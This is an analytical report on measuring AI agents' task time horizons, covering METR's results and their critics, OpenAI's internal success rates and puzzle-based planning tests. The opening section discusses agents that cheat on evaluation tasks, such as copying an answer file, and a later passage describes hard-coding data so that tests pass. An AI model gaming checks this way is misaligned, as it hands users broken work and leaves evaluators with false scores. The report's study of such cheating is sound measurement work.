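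### When the horizon depends on how evaluators score cheating

Even a suite with enough long tasks may not produce a single time horizon. METR obtained three incompatible horizons for GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model from 2026, depending on how it scored runs in which the agent cheated.

To see how much this choice can matter, suppose an agent makes 100 runs on eight-hour tasks. It passes 40 honestly, fails 40 honestly and cheats in the other 20. An evaluator who counts cheating as failure records a success rate of 40%. One who drops the 20 runs records 50%, and one who accepts their passing scores records 60%. If the curve has a slope of 0.4, the agent's 50% horizon is about four hours by the first method, eight by the second and 16 by the third.

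None of these figures is definitively correct. Counting cheating as failure measures what a user would get, because an agent that copies the answer file has not repaired the invoicing program. But it may understate the agent's ability, since the agent might have completed the task honestly if there had been no shortcut. Dropping the runs with cheating assumes that the agent would have passed those tasks at its usual rate, which is too generous if it mostly cheats when it is stuck.

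Accepting a score earned through a shortcut makes sense only if the instructions arguably allowed the shortcut. Reviewers therefore have to decide what the instructions permitted, and if an agent cheats often, its horizon depends on many of these decisions. The confidence interval doesn't include this uncertainty, because METR settles the scores before it draws its random samples of tasks and runs.

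### The longer tasks of November 2026

In November 2026, Kinniment and colleagues published METR's next attempt to raise the measurement ceiling. They focused on abilities that could speed up AI research and tested only publicly available models.

The press article *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports, citing the news site The Information, that recent models, including OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, can finish tasks that take a person about a working week. It gives a doubling time of roughly 3.6 months.

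A doubling time of 3.6 months is about 110 days, or a tenfold increase per year. It falls between METR's January figures of 131 days since 2023 and 89 days since 2024. This doesn't show that growth slowed after January, because the new figure comes from different tasks and Faisal doesn't give the period it covers. METR's original headline figure was a doubling every seven months, measured from 2019. Newsroom America writes that the original chart showed a doubling every four months, which is closer to METR's later estimate for models released since 2023. The 3.6-month and seven-month figures cover different periods, so the gap between them doesn't show that progress has suddenly doubled in speed.

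A horizon of one working week, about 40 hours, fits the earlier measurements reasonably well. Claude Mythos Preview had a horizon of at least 16 hours in early 2026, and OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September. At a doubling time of 3.6 months, 16 hours would grow to between 42 and 51 hours in five or six months. But the 16-hour figure was a lower bound, so this agreement is weak evidence that the trend held.

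Naam describes how Benjamin Todd, the founder of the careers organisation 80,000 Hours, reached a similar figure with a different method. AI companies and research groups combine results from many tests into a single capability score. Among models that METR has measured, such scores predict the time horizon fairly well. On the widely used Epoch Capabilities Index, an increase of about five points corresponds to a doubling of the 80% horizon. Todd used Anthropic's internal version of the score to estimate that the strongest available models could complete tasks of 30 to 40 hours.

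His estimate isn't a fully independent check, because it converts test scores into hours using a relationship derived from METR's earlier horizons. Any error in those horizons therefore affects his estimate too. It also assumes that the relationship holds beyond 16 hours, the point past which METR no longer considers its own measurements reliable.

Longer tasks are harder to time. To time a week-long task as METR timed its shorter ones, an evaluator would have to pay several professionals for a week each, and some of them would fail. According to Newsroom America, the lengths of the added tasks are estimates. In METR's earlier comparison, 80% of its researchers' estimates were within a factor of four of a task's true length. If the new estimates are equally accurate, a task labelled 40 hours could take a skilled person anywhere from ten hours to four weeks of full-time work. The press accounts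 don't give a success rate either, though "can finish" most likely means a 50% success rate, as in METR's earlier headlines.

### Tasks that call for judgment

One of the November tasks that METR's researchers score themselves is to design a new AI evaluation. The model has to decide what is worth measuring and foresee how an agent might get a high score without having the ability being tested. A script can check that the resulting program runs, but not that the evaluation is a good one.

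Press accounts differ on how well the models did. Newsroom America, summarising an article in MIT Technology Review, reports that METR's staff found none of the AI-designed evaluations useful. It also reports that METR rates newer models such as Claude Opus 5.5 "borderline above the bar" on these tasks, compared with "clearly below the bar" a year earlier. Faisal writes that no model cleared the bar on judgment-heavy work.

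The two statements in Newsroom America's account are compatible if the bar is a minimum standard, because an evaluation could be competently designed and still add nothing to the ones METR already has. Faisal's statement is harder to reconcile with them, unless he counts a borderline result as a failure. On any of these readings, models improved over the year but had not yet produced an evaluation that METR wanted to use.

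In a second task, models scored philosophical arguments and did worse than people. The task tests judgment with very little planning, since a model can read and score an argument in a few steps. The result therefore suggests that length isn't the only thing limiting agents on open-ended work. An agent with a time horizon of a week could still be unable to tell which of two ideas is worth a week of work.

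One likely reason for the gap is how companies train models. In reinforcement learning, a model makes many attempts at a problem, and training strengthens whatever led to success. This works well in mathematics and programming, where software can check an answer immediately. It is harder to apply to a choice of research direction, because nobody may know for months whether the choice was good, and experts may disagree even then. The tasks that are easiest to score are therefore also the easiest to train on, which would make agents perform better on METR's older suites than on most of the work people do.

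It is still unclear how far progress on checkable tasks carries over to hard-to-check ones. The improvement on evaluation design suggests that some of it does. But the evidence is ratings by one organisation's staff, and a move from "clearly below" to "borderline above" can't be converted into hours or a doubling time. Matt Putz, a researcher at METR, expects trends on hard-to-check tasks to remain difficult to establish. The computer scientist Sayash Kapoor welcomed the more creative tasks and said he was not surprised that models fall short on them.

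### Other kinds of work

Nearly all of METR's tasks involve software engineering, machine learning or cybersecurity. In follow-up work from July 2025, METR calculated time horizons in other domains and found similar exponential trends, though the horizons differed greatly in length. It expects horizons across all economically valuable tasks to range over several orders of magnitude. An agent with a ten-hour horizon on software would have a six-minute horizon in a field where horizons are 100 times shorter, and a 36-second horizon where they are 1,000 times shorter.

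Marcus also argues that a 16-hour horizon on software tasks doesn't show that a model can do most things a person can do in 16 hours. No amount of success on software tasks would show, for example, that a model can watch a new two-hour film and discuss its plot sensibly, which few people would call difficult.

If time horizons in the weaker fields grow at a similar rate, those fields are behind by a fixed amount of time. A field with a time horizon a hundred times shorter would be 6.6 doublings behind, or about two years at a doubling time of 3.6 months. METR's finding covers domains in which it could obtain both human times and clear scores, so it doesn't show that the same growth extends to work where success is hard to define.

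## How far the time horizon predicts real work

An increase in an agent's time horizon from one hour to ten means that people can now give it jobs ten times as long only if four assumptions hold. Jobs that take people longer must also be harder for AI, METR's human times must be accurate, the test tasks must resemble ordinary work, and success on them must carry over to projects inside real organisations. Critics have challenged all four, and data from the autumn of 2026 make it possible to check several of the challenges.

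### Human time and difficulty for AI

METR reported in 2025 that human time strongly predicts whether a model will complete a task. Its formula assumes something more specific, which is that every doubling of human time adds the same amount of difficulty. Drew Nguyen and Fithian, statisticians at the University of California, Berkeley, tested this in October 2026 on METR's results for 228 tasks and 26 models. They used the formula

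log(p / (1 − p)) = α − β f(log₂ t)

The left side is the logarithm of the odds of success, t is the human time, and α is the agent's ability. The slope β and the function f are the same for all agents. METR's formula makes f a straight line. Nguyen and Fithian instead used a spline, a smooth curve that can bend to follow the data, and required only that it never slope downward.

The fitted curve is close to straight for most task lengths but almost flat between two and thirty minutes. If an agent completes half of all three-minute tasks, a straight line with the slope of 0.4 from the Claude Opus 4.5 example predicts that it will complete 21% of thirty-minute tasks. With the almost flat curve, it would complete nearly half. A small gain in ability can therefore raise an agent's horizon from three minutes to thirty, while another tenfold increase, to five hours, takes a much larger gain.

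Nguyen and Fithian also fitted a second model, in which a task can be easier or harder than expected from the time it takes humans. This model accounts for the tendency of repeated runs of one agent on one task to end the same way. In METR's data, 83% of agent-task pairs have all passes or all failures, compared with about 60% expected if the runs were independent. Running an agent eight times on one task therefore reveals much less about its ability than running it once on each of eight tasks.

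Both new models beat the straight-line version on all twelve measures of how well they predicted results on task families left out of the fit. Most of the improvement came from agents with horizons of two to fifteen minutes, mainly from the GPT-4 era. All the curves nearly coincide for the strongest agents, so the new models barely change recent horizons.

The flat stretch probably doesn't explain why growth has looked faster since 2024, when the leading models passed through it. Nguyen and Fithian rescaled their ability scores and compared them with METR's published horizons, and the two series were almost identical (R² = 0.996), so a chart of ability would show nearly the same acceleration. METR's chart seems to be a good record of how agents' ability has grown, even where the minutes on its axis are misleading.

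Nguyen and Fithian had no tasks that take people longer than about 30 hours, and they see no reason to assume the straight line continues beyond that. If difficulty hardly rises between a one-day task and a one-week task, a modest improvement could move an agent's horizon from one to the other. If difficulty rises steeply, even real improvements might barely move the horizon. METR's November 2026 tasks extend into this range.

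Outside software, how long a task takes a person can be a poor guide to how hard it is for AI. Nguyen and Fithian cite METR's finding that human time correlated only weakly with AI success on video-understanding tasks. They also cite a 2026 study by Matthias Mertens and colleagues, which found that human time predicted AI success poorly across a broad range of economically relevant work.

### The people METR timed

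Nguyen and Fithian assume that METR measured the human times well, but Witkin argues in *Against the METR graph* that it did not. METR hired 140 engineers for HCAST, mainly through its employees' professional networks, and the original study used 286 successful attempts, or about three per task. Witkin thinks these are far too few people, from too narrow a group, to represent software engineers in general.

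He also objects that METR rewarded slow work by paying by the hour, but contractors could earn bonuses too. Finishing a task earned a bonus of half the hourly rate multiplied by the average time people spent on it, and finishing fastest earned the full rate multiplied by that average. On a two-hour task at $80 an hour, dawdling for an extra hour would earn $80 but could lose a $160 bonus. This gave contractors a reason to hurry if they had a good chance of being fastest, but not if they had no chance. The pay scheme may therefore have distorted the times, but not all in one direction.

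Witkin's objection to the sample matters more for the length of the horizons than for their growth. If METR's contractors all work twice as fast as typical engineers, every horizon is half as long as it would be with typical engineers, but the doubling time is the same. ErnestScribbler's November 2026 robustness check hardly changed the doubling times. ErnestScribbler also found that a systematic error as large as the usual difference between people would raise or lower horizons by a factor of 2.3, which is about four months of progress at a doubling time of 3.6 months.

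Other changes in the same check had smaller effects. Allowing for uncertainty in the human times widened the confidence intervals for horizons by 14%. Accounting for failed human attempts raised the horizons by 28% to 47%, so METR may be underestimating agents by discarding those attempts.

An error that grows with task length could change the trend. ErnestScribbler had no data to test whether stronger contractors did the harder tasks. If the people who did ten-hour tasks were twice as fast as those who did ten-minute tasks, METR would be underestimating growth. A rise in the measured horizon from ten minutes to ten hours is a 60-fold increase, but it would have been 120-fold if everyone had worked at the same speed.

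However, METR (2026) found that a penalty in its software had exaggerated the growth in time horizons, because it tended to lower the 50% horizons of weak models and raise those of strong ones. METR removed the penalty in March. Random errors in task lengths may also have exaggerated growth, since METR's correction for them lowered the 50% horizon of Claude Opus 4.6 but made little difference to models before Claude Opus 4.5.

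METR also combined its corrections. With the adjustment for random errors, Opus 4.6's 50% horizon was between 6 hours 49 minutes and 7 hours 51 minutes across four types of curve. On private tasks alone, it was between 5 hours 9 minutes and 5 hours 36 minutes. METR warns against taking these figures too literally, but the first range is at least a third below the headline figure of 12 hours, and the second is less than half that figure. These results support Lee's suggestion in April that the apparent acceleration of early 2026 might be a statistical artefact.

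Witkin is also concerned that models may have seen the answers in training. He identified 35 of the 46 HCAST task families in the original study. Eleven consisted of tasks with public solutions, and ten more consisted of tasks that were public without their solutions. METR's count is much lower: 34 of the 228 tasks in its January 2026 suite have public statements and solutions. Witkin counted whole families in the older suite, which may explain part of the difference. Removing the public tasks changed most models' 50% horizons only slightly, so memorised answers are unlikely to account for much of the growth in horizons.

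Defenders of the trend can cite METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025), which estimated horizons of 50 to more than 200 minutes on other benchmarks covering science questions, mathematics contests and programming, with doubling times of two to six months. In a comment on Transformer, the site that published his essay, Witkin replied that annotators had guessed how long many of these tasks take humans, that the tasks were just as unrealistic, and that AI companies train their models heavily for these benchmarks. METR also called the individual results noisy. The benchmarks' agreement is still some evidence of rapid growth, but weaker evidence than if their faults were unrelated.

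Even if the human times were perfect, the measurements would not determine how the time horizon will grow. Jonas Moss's *(Updated) METR’s data can’t distinguish between trajectories* fitted four growth curves to METR's January data. All four fit about equally well and give similar values for the past, but their forecasts differ greatly.

### Test tasks and ordinary jobs

METR accepts much of the criticism that its tasks are unrealistic. Witkin quotes five differences from real work that METR listed in its original study. Software scores every task, no other agents are involved, resources are seldom scarce, a single mistake rarely ruins the attempt, and the environment usually changes only when the agent changes it. Someone repairing a real company's invoicing program might have none of these advantages. A wrong bill could go out to a customer, and a colleague could edit the same code during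 the repair.

METR broke these differences down into 16 "messiness factors" and scored its longer tasks on them. No model in the original study succeeded on more than 30% of the messier half, and Witkin thinks METR should have made this its main result. But the models in that study were from March 2025 or earlier, so the result is weak evidence about current agents. The messier tasks may also have been longer, in which case length caused some of the failures.

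Messiness clearly makes tasks harder, but METR found no sign that it slows progress. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025) reports three further experiments on somewhat more realistic tasks, in which METR found little evidence of slower progress. METR did not rule out slower progress across the full range of a software engineer's work.

An agent's time horizon also depends on whose work is timed. If a newcomer needs two hours to fix the invoicing program and the company's own programmer needs twenty minutes, an agent with a two-hour horizon measured against the newcomer has only a twenty-minute horizon measured against the programmer. METR's paper reports that horizons can differ by a large factor depending on which people serve as the reference. A company should use the newcomer's time if it would otherwise hire a freelancer, and the experienced employee's time if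 it is deciding whether to take work away from that employee.

Automatic scoring may also overstate what agents can do. A script can check that the invoicing program's totals are right, but it won't detect that the agent typed this month's customers directly into the code, so that the program will fail again next month. In 2025, METR compared automatic scoring on open-source projects with holistic scoring, in which a person judges whether the whole contribution is usable. Code that passed the tests often still needed work to be usable.

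METR later found that the maintainers of the software, who decide which changes to accept, would reject about half of the agents' SWE-bench solutions that passed the automated tests. If maintainers rejected the same share at every task length, even an agent that passed every test would produce acceptable code only about half the time, so it would have no 80% time horizon for acceptable code.

The rejections probably make agents look worse than they would in ordinary work. Maintainers ask human contributors to revise their code too, and an agent that can respond to comments may fix most of the problems in a second attempt. These problems matter most when nobody reviews the work. If a user lets an agent change a program for weeks and checks only that the tests pass, the program may work but be hard for anyone to maintain.

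Some jobs have no test that shows whether the work succeeded. Lee points out that in real workplaces it may be unclear what needs doing, the goal may change, and people may disagree about whether the result is any good. Marcus adds that a software engineer's job may include overseeing projects that last months or years. METR's judgment tasks of November 2026 cover some of this work, but they don't yet provide a time horizon for it.

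### Success rates inside OpenAI

Since September 2026, OpenAI has published estimates of how often agents complete its researchers' own tasks without help. These tasks avoid many of the problems with benchmarks because they are jobs that somebody wanted done. According to OpenAI, success rose from 23% in March to 46% in October on tasks of two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% on tasks of four to eight hours.

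The November report gives success rates for many kinds of work. TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks* lists August-to-October rates of 69% for communication, 58% for analysis and 43% for building research infrastructure. The Russian article *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026) adds 72% for answering technical questions and 29% for building the environments in which OpenAI trains and evaluates models.

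OpenAI warned that researchers may have changed which tasks they delegate, according to Infobae's *OpenAI reveló que sus agentes de inteligencia artificial ya completan* (2026). Such a change could explain part of the improvement since March. Suppose researchers delegate only two kinds of work, monitoring training runs (79% success) and writing code that serves models to users (25%). If monitoring goes from 20% to 40% of the tasks, overall success rises from 36% to 47% even though the agents have not improved.

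The mix of tasks could also have shifted toward harder ones. In October, researchers ran the equivalent of 5.7 eight-hour agent workdays per person per day, 11 times as much as in May. They were probably delegating some tasks they would once have done themselves. If those tasks were harder, the success rates understate how much the agents improved. The totals alone aren't enough to determine which effect was larger.

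The failures in OpenAI's data also differ from those in METR's. Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Says Its Team Relies on AI Coding Agents* reports that, in the company's earlier data, a person had to intervene in more than half of the four-to-eight-hour jobs. Some of those jobs may have needed only a short correction, and the researcher may still have saved most of a day. But TechRadar notes that work that looks finished can contain mistakes that take substantial effort to correct. If nobody had noticed such mistakes when OpenAI estimated success, its success rates are too high.

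Researchers value the agents highly despite these failure rates. OpenAI asked its researchers what they would give up to keep the best coding agents for three months, and the median answer was 40% of their team's headcount. In another internal poll, 27 of 28 researchers preferred the company's newest model to a mid-career engineer combined with a 2024 model. Both questions were hypothetical, and OpenAI sells the product. Still, an agent that fails half the time could be worth having if it is cheap to run and the researcher can tell a good result from a bad one.

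### How large is the gap?

In *The Real World vs the Graphs*, Naam uses company data to argue that benchmark horizons are badly misleading. He calculates that agents succeed 80% of the time only on tasks of about nine minutes at Google and 16 minutes at OpenAI. The Google figure comes from a chart covering a single period, which the company published with its Gemini Argon model. He estimates that benchmarks imply 80% horizons 41 times as long as Google's and 33 times as long as OpenAI's.

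Those multiples imply benchmark horizons of about six hours for Google and nine for OpenAI. Naam derived both horizons from scores on the Epoch Capabilities Index, and METR did not measure either. Both exceed four hours, the 80% horizon he gives for Claude Mythos Preview. If the relationship between index scores and horizons no longer holds beyond that point, some of the gap comes from the conversion.

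Moss argues that METR's 80% horizons are about ten times too long because tasks of equal length vary so much in difficulty. That correction would shrink the 33-fold gap further, to about threefold, but it looks doubtful. METR's alternative curves mostly gave longer 80% horizons, and Nguyen and Fithian's second model, which also allows difficulty to vary among tasks of equal length, gives nearly the same curves as METR's method for the strongest agents.

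Choosing 80% instead of 50% success accounts for only about half of the gap, measured in doublings. This is a rough estimate from OpenAI's two success rates for October, 46% on tasks of two to four hours and 35% on tasks of four to eight hours. I place these rates at the middle of their ranges, 2.8 and 5.7 hours, which are one doubling apart. A logistic curve through the two points has a slope of 0.46 per doubling, a 50% horizon of 2.2 hours and an 80% horizon of 16 minutes. Press accounts of METR's November results put the best agents at about 40 hours, presumably at 50% success, which is 18 times OpenAI's 2.2 hours.

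An 80% success rate on long, unfamiliar tasks would be high for a person too, which is a reason not to treat it as the natural standard. *Is METR Underestimating LLM Time Horizons?* compares models with METR's human contractors, who often failed long tasks. It defines a horizon as the longest task on which a model is more reliable than those people. That horizon doubled every 1.9 months, compared with 6.8 months for METR's 50% horizon over the same period. The comparison probably makes the models look too good, since METR considers its contractors' success rates artificially low.

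Naam's adjustments favour the agents. He raised OpenAI's success rates to allow for ambiguous or impossible requests and for faults in the tools, and the gap would be larger without these changes. It is hard to know how much to adjust. If a fifth of the tasks had been impossible as set, the agents' success rates on the rest would have been about 58% and 44% instead of 46% and 35%. The 50% horizon from the rough estimate would rise from 2.2 hours to about 4, and the 80% horizon from 16 minutes to 44. An 80% horizon is especially sensitive because a few impossible tasks make up a large share of the failures it allows.

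The rough estimate of 16 minutes matches Naam's adjusted figure, partly by luck, since his unadjusted figure was lower. OpenAI's agents presumably fail more short tasks than a curve fitted to the longer ones predicts. This may be partly because explaining a ten-minute job to an agent can take almost as long as doing it, so researchers do the simple ones themselves and delegate those that have already given them trouble.

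Familiarity with the work could explain much of the remaining gap. Naam cites estimates that a specialist may be up to ten times faster than METR's reference engineers, and he is right that this doesn't fully explain a 33-fold gap. But if OpenAI's estimated hours describe its own researchers, and they are ten times faster, the gap falls to about threefold at 80% success and twofold at 50%. METR's confidence intervals often span a factor of two in each direction. If the researchers are only five times faster, the gaps would be about sevenfold and fourfold, which are harder to attribute to error.

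So METR's figures and OpenAI's may largely be compatible, but METR's horizon still isn't a good guide for a manager at OpenAI. The company's data suggest that an agent there will succeed half the time on jobs that would take a researcher about two hours, rather than 40. For jobs that involve the code that serves models to users, the length is considerably shorter.

Naam also claims that the gap is growing. For forecasts, this matters more than the gap's size, because a constant 33-fold gap would only put real work about five doublings behind the benchmarks, or 18 months at METR's latest pace. He finds that OpenAI's 80% horizon grew much more slowly between June and October than it would have on METR's trend. The rough estimate shows the same pattern over a longer period.

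| | March 2026 | October 2026 | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Success on 2-to-4-hour tasks | 23% | 46% | 2 times |
| Success on 4-to-8-hour tasks | 13% | 35% | 2.7 times |
| Implied 50% horizon | 51 minutes | 2.2 hours | 2.6 times |
| Implied 80% horizon | 13 minutes | 16 minutes | 1.3 times |

At these rates, the 50% horizon doubles about every five months, but the 80% horizon doubles only every 19 months. The 80% horizon grows more slowly because the October curve is shallower than the March one. METR has warned that, because its method describes the whole curve with only two numbers, an agent's improvement on hard tasks can lower its estimated 80% horizon.

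In METR's tests, a single slope for all agents predicted results better than separate slopes. If we use the same slope for March and October, midway between their separate ones, both of OpenAI's horizons double about every three and a half months, almost exactly METR's latest rate. This doesn't refute Naam, whose monthly data are more detailed than these four percentages, but it means his evidence for a widening gap depends heavily on how well anyone can estimate an 80% horizon from the tasks OpenAI's researchers happened to delegate. OpenAI could remove the effect of researchers' choices by giving each new model the same set of past requests.

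## Tests that count steps and examine plans

A time horizon depends on how long a task takes people, so it doesn't show how many moves an agent planned or which move was wrong. Researchers who want to examine the plan itself often use puzzles, because puzzles have exact rules and a short program can check every move of a proposed solution. For some puzzles, mathematicians also know the smallest number of moves that will work, so researchers can measure the length of the task without timing people.

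### Blocksworld and the Tower of Hanoi

Blocksworld is a decades-old test for planning software. Lettered blocks stand in stacks on a table, and the solver has to rearrange them into a given pattern. *Search, Fail, Recover* (2026) lists four actions: picking up a block from the table, putting one down, stacking one on another, and unstacking one. The solver can hold only one block at a time and can't take a block that has another on top.

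Suppose block C is on block A, block B is on the table, and the goal is a stack with A on B and B on C. The difficulty is in seeing how one part of the goal interferes with the other. If a solver starts by putting B on C, it buries A under two blocks. If it starts by clearing A and putting it on B, it has to take A off again before it can put B on C. The shortest plan moves C to the table, puts B on C and then puts A on B, which takes six actions if each pick-up and put-down counts as one.

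In 2023, Karthik Valmeekam and colleagues included Blocksworld in PlanBench, a set of planning tests for language models. One version, Mystery Blocksworld, replaces the names of the actions with unrelated words, so a model can't rely on familiar examples of stacking blocks and has to work from the rules. Language models of the time did badly even on small puzzles. To produce a valid plan, a model has to keep track of where every block is after each action, and the models often failed to do this.

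The Tower of Hanoi has three pegs and a stack of disks on one of them, with the largest at the bottom. The solver must move the stack to another peg, one disk at a time, without ever putting a larger disk on a smaller one. To move *n* disks, the solver must move the *n* − 1 smaller ones out of the way, move the largest, and then move the smaller ones back on top of it. The fewest moves needed is therefore M(*n*) = 2M(*n* − 1) + 1. Since one disk takes one move, *n* disks take 2ⁿ − 1. Ten disks need at least 1,023 moves, and each extra disk roughly doubles the minimum number of moves without changing the rules.

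### The dispute over "The Illusion of Thinking"

In *The Illusion of Thinking* (June 2025), Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues at Apple used puzzles like these to argue that reasoning models have a basic weakness. Reasoning models are language models trained to write a long chain of thought before they answer. The researchers tested several, including Claude 3.7 Sonnet, DeepSeek-R1 and OpenAI's o3-mini, on four puzzles, each at increasing sizes. Besides the Tower of Hanoi and Blocksworld, they used Checker Jumping, in which two colours of checkers swap sides, and River Crossing. In River Crossing, actors and their talent agents cross a river in a small boat, and no actor may be near a rival's agent unless their own agent is there too.

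On the smallest puzzles, models without long reasoning did as well as the reasoning models or better. Reasoning helped on medium-sized puzzles. Beyond a certain size, which varied by model and puzzle, accuracy fell to almost zero for both kinds of model. Near that point the reasoning models began to write less, even though most had plenty of their token allowance left. The collapse came at about the same size even when the prompt gave the solution method and the model only had to carry it out.

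Shojaee and colleagues also found that the number of moves did not reliably predict where a model would fail. Claude 3.7 Sonnet nearly always solved the five-disk Tower of Hanoi, which takes 31 moves, but failed a River Crossing puzzle with three pairs, which takes 11. It made more than 100 correct moves in the Tower of Hanoi with ten disks but fewer than 50 with twelve. The researchers suspected that large River Crossing puzzles are rare on the web, so the models had seen few examples in training.

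Lawsen (2025), in *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking*, replied within days that the results mostly reflected how the experiments were designed. By his account, the Anthropic model Claude Opus did most of the writing. One of the objections invalidated part of the data. Shojaee and colleagues had tested River Crossing with six or more pairs and a three-seat boat, a puzzle that has no solution, and had counted every attempt as a failure.

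Lawsen also objected that long solutions may not fit into a model's answer. At about ten tokens per move, Tower of Hanoi solutions have the following lengths.

| Disks | Fewest moves | Approximate tokens to list them |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 31 | 310 |
| 8 | 255 | 2,550 |
| 10 | 1,023 | 10,230 |
| 12 | 4,095 | 40,950 |
| 13 | 8,191 | 81,910 |
| 15 | 32,767 | 327,670 |

With a limit of 64,000 tokens, a model can list the solution for twelve disks but not for thirteen. Lawsen acknowledged that most models failed at fewer than nine disks. He attributed this to models cutting their answers short, and cited one that wrote that it would stop to keep its answer from getting too long. When he asked several models for a short program that prints the solution for 15 disks, they nearly always wrote a correct one, though he ran only a few trials.

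Apple's revised paper drops the impossible River Crossing puzzles and the largest Hanoi towers. Its main reply is that the models made wrong moves early. With eight disks, the first error typically came around move 40 of 255, when the model had used only a small part of its token allowance. Lawsen's explanation could account for answers that break off early, but not for illegal moves at that point. The impossible puzzles don't explain the River Crossing results either, since most of the models already failed with three pairs.

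Shojaee and colleagues also tested whether randomness in choosing tokens caused the failures. Models usually pick each token partly at random, so a long list of moves offers many chances for a wrong pick. DeepSeek-R1 failed completely at eight disks when they turned the randomness off, but with the usual randomness it solved 18% of the eight-disk puzzles and didn't collapse until nine.

Dellibarda Varela, Romero-Sorozabal and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking*, tested the output-limit explanation more directly. They gave Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro the current position of the disks and asked for only the next few moves, then repeated this from the new position. No single answer had to be long, but the model still began to fail at around eight disks. When two copies of the model took turns, they did worse and struggled with as few as four disks. They mostly avoided illegal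 moves but went back and forth without getting closer to the goal.

The results for River Crossing were very different. When Dellibarda Varela and colleagues used only solvable puzzles, Gemini 2.5 Pro reliably got 100 pairs across in a four-seat boat. It had the most trouble with four or five pairs and a three-seat boat.

Some of the reported failures were artefacts, as Lawsen argued, but the models also made real mistakes on fairly short Hanoi solutions, as Shojaee and colleagues reported. The program-writing result doesn't settle the rest of the disagreement, because writing a program and listing moves test different abilities. A Hanoi program is a standard textbook exercise that a model may remember, and the model can write one without keeping track of any disks. But an agent with tools would normally write the program, so its inability to list 255 moves without one may hardly matter in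 practice.

### Long solutions with simple rules

A player can solve the Tower of Hanoi by alternating between shifting the smallest disk to the next peg, always in the same direction, and making the only legal move that doesn't involve the smallest disk. Whether the number of disks is odd or even determines the direction. A player following this rule never has to compare options, however many disks there are, which Lawsen describes as a branching factor of one.

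The River Crossing puzzle with 100 pairs is just as repetitive. Two pairs cross in the four-seat boat and one pair brings it back, and this repeats until everyone is across, which takes 197 crossings. Every actor travels with their own agent, so the crossings never violate the restriction on rival agents. With five pairs and a three-seat boat, two pairs can't cross together, and far fewer sequences of crossings lead to a solution.

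A high move count therefore shows that a model can apply a rule accurately many times, which is only part of planning. It doesn't show that the model can search, meaning try out several sequences in its reasoning and discard those that don't reach the goal. The Tower of Hanoi also doesn't test replanning, because nothing unexpected happens and the solver, unlike the agent repairing the invoicing program, can see everything it needs from the start.

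Even Blocksworld has a shortcut. A solver can put every block on the table and then build the required stacks from the bottom up. This always works, and it prevents one part of the goal from interfering with another, but it can take many more moves than necessary. If only the top block of a ten-block tower is out of place, a solver using this shortcut still takes the whole tower apart.

A test that requires the shortest plan rules out this shortcut. Finding the shortest Blocksworld plan is NP-hard, so no known method stays fast as the number of blocks grows. Lawsen noticed that Apple's prompt asked for the fewest moves, although its checker accepted any valid plan. Some models may therefore have tried to solve a much harder problem than the one Apple scored.

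### Where newer models stand

Some recent models score close to the maximum on PlanBench. *End-to-end PDDL Planning with Hardcoded and Dynamic Agents* (2025) reports that Google's Gemini 3 Flash, working alone, averaged about 97% on four sets of PlanBench tasks, including Mystery Blocksworld. OpenAI's GPT-5.4 did much worse alone. When it worked within a larger planning system that uses PDDL, a formal language for describing planning problems, it solved every task in three of the sets and over 90% of the fourth. GPT-5.4's scores within that system reflect the whole system, not just the model's own planning.

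The Blocksworld tasks in PlanBench are also small, with at most five blocks and shortest plans of at most 16 steps. Corrêa, Pereira and Seipp (2025), in *Frontier Large Language Models Rival State-of-the-Art Planners*, created 360 new tasks of eight types from a 2023 planning competition, including much larger Blocksworld puzzles with up to 477 blocks and plans of more than 1,000 steps. The models received each task in PDDL and had no tools, so they couldn't write a search program and run it. A separate program checked every plan.

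Corrêa and colleagues compared the models with classical planners, which are programs that search systematically for a plan. Each planner had 30 minutes per task on an ordinary processor. They also made a second version of every task, with all the names replaced by random strings. The renaming doesn't affect a classical planner, but a model can no longer use words such as "truck" and "drive" as clues.

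| Model or planner | Solved with ordinary names (of 360) | Solved with random names (of 360) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 0 | 0 |
| GPT-4.1 | 20 | 0 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 157 | 93 |
| GPT-5 | 205 | 152 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 245 | 231 |
| LAMA (a standard classical planner) | 204 | 204 |
| Scorpion Maidu (a competition winner) | 234 | 234 |

Gemini 3.1 Pro, a Google model from 2026, narrowly beat the best planner when the problems used ordinary names and nearly matched it when the names were random. Earlier models depended much more on familiar words. These results contradict the claim in *Search, Fail, Recover* that standard language models reliably fail on problems with more than a few blocks. That paper cites only studies from 2023 and 2024.

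Gemini 3.1 Pro's chain of thought shows that, despite the random names, it often recognised tasks from its training in four of the eight types, including Sokoban, a game about pushing boxes around a warehouse. But recognition seems to have made little difference. When random names replaced the ordinary ones, the model's total fell from 104 to 97 on those four types and from 141 to 134 on the four it never recognised.

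Several of the models' plans were longer than 200 steps, and GPT-5 produced a valid 1,729-step plan for an elevator problem. Many of these plans probably needed little search. Corrêa and colleagues found that models did especially well on types of task with repetitive action patterns, and that Gemini 3.1 Pro often used the Blocksworld shortcut of putting all the blocks on the table first. In Sokoban, where one wrong push can make the puzzle unsolvable, Gemini 3.1 Pro solved 15 of 45 tasks and Scorpion Maidu solved 22.

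Repetition doesn't fully explain the results. Gemini 3.1 Pro solved only 36 of the 45 elevator tasks, while the classical planners solved all of them. In all of these tests, any valid plan counted as a solution. Classical planners are still decisively better at finding the shortest plan, and they often need only seconds on one processor where a language model needs a large cluster of specialised chips.

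In *Empirical Evidence of Complexity-Induced Limits in Large Language Models* (2026), Utsho, Ameen and colleagues still found the pattern that Apple had reported. They tested six models, including GPT-5 Pro and Gemini 3 Pro Preview, on nine puzzles ranging from the Tower of Hanoi to Sudoku and Rubik's Cube. Accuracy was high on small puzzles, then dropped sharply as the puzzles grew, often by more than half. They argue that real reasoning would get worse gradually, so a sudden drop suggests that the models rely on brittle shortcuts.

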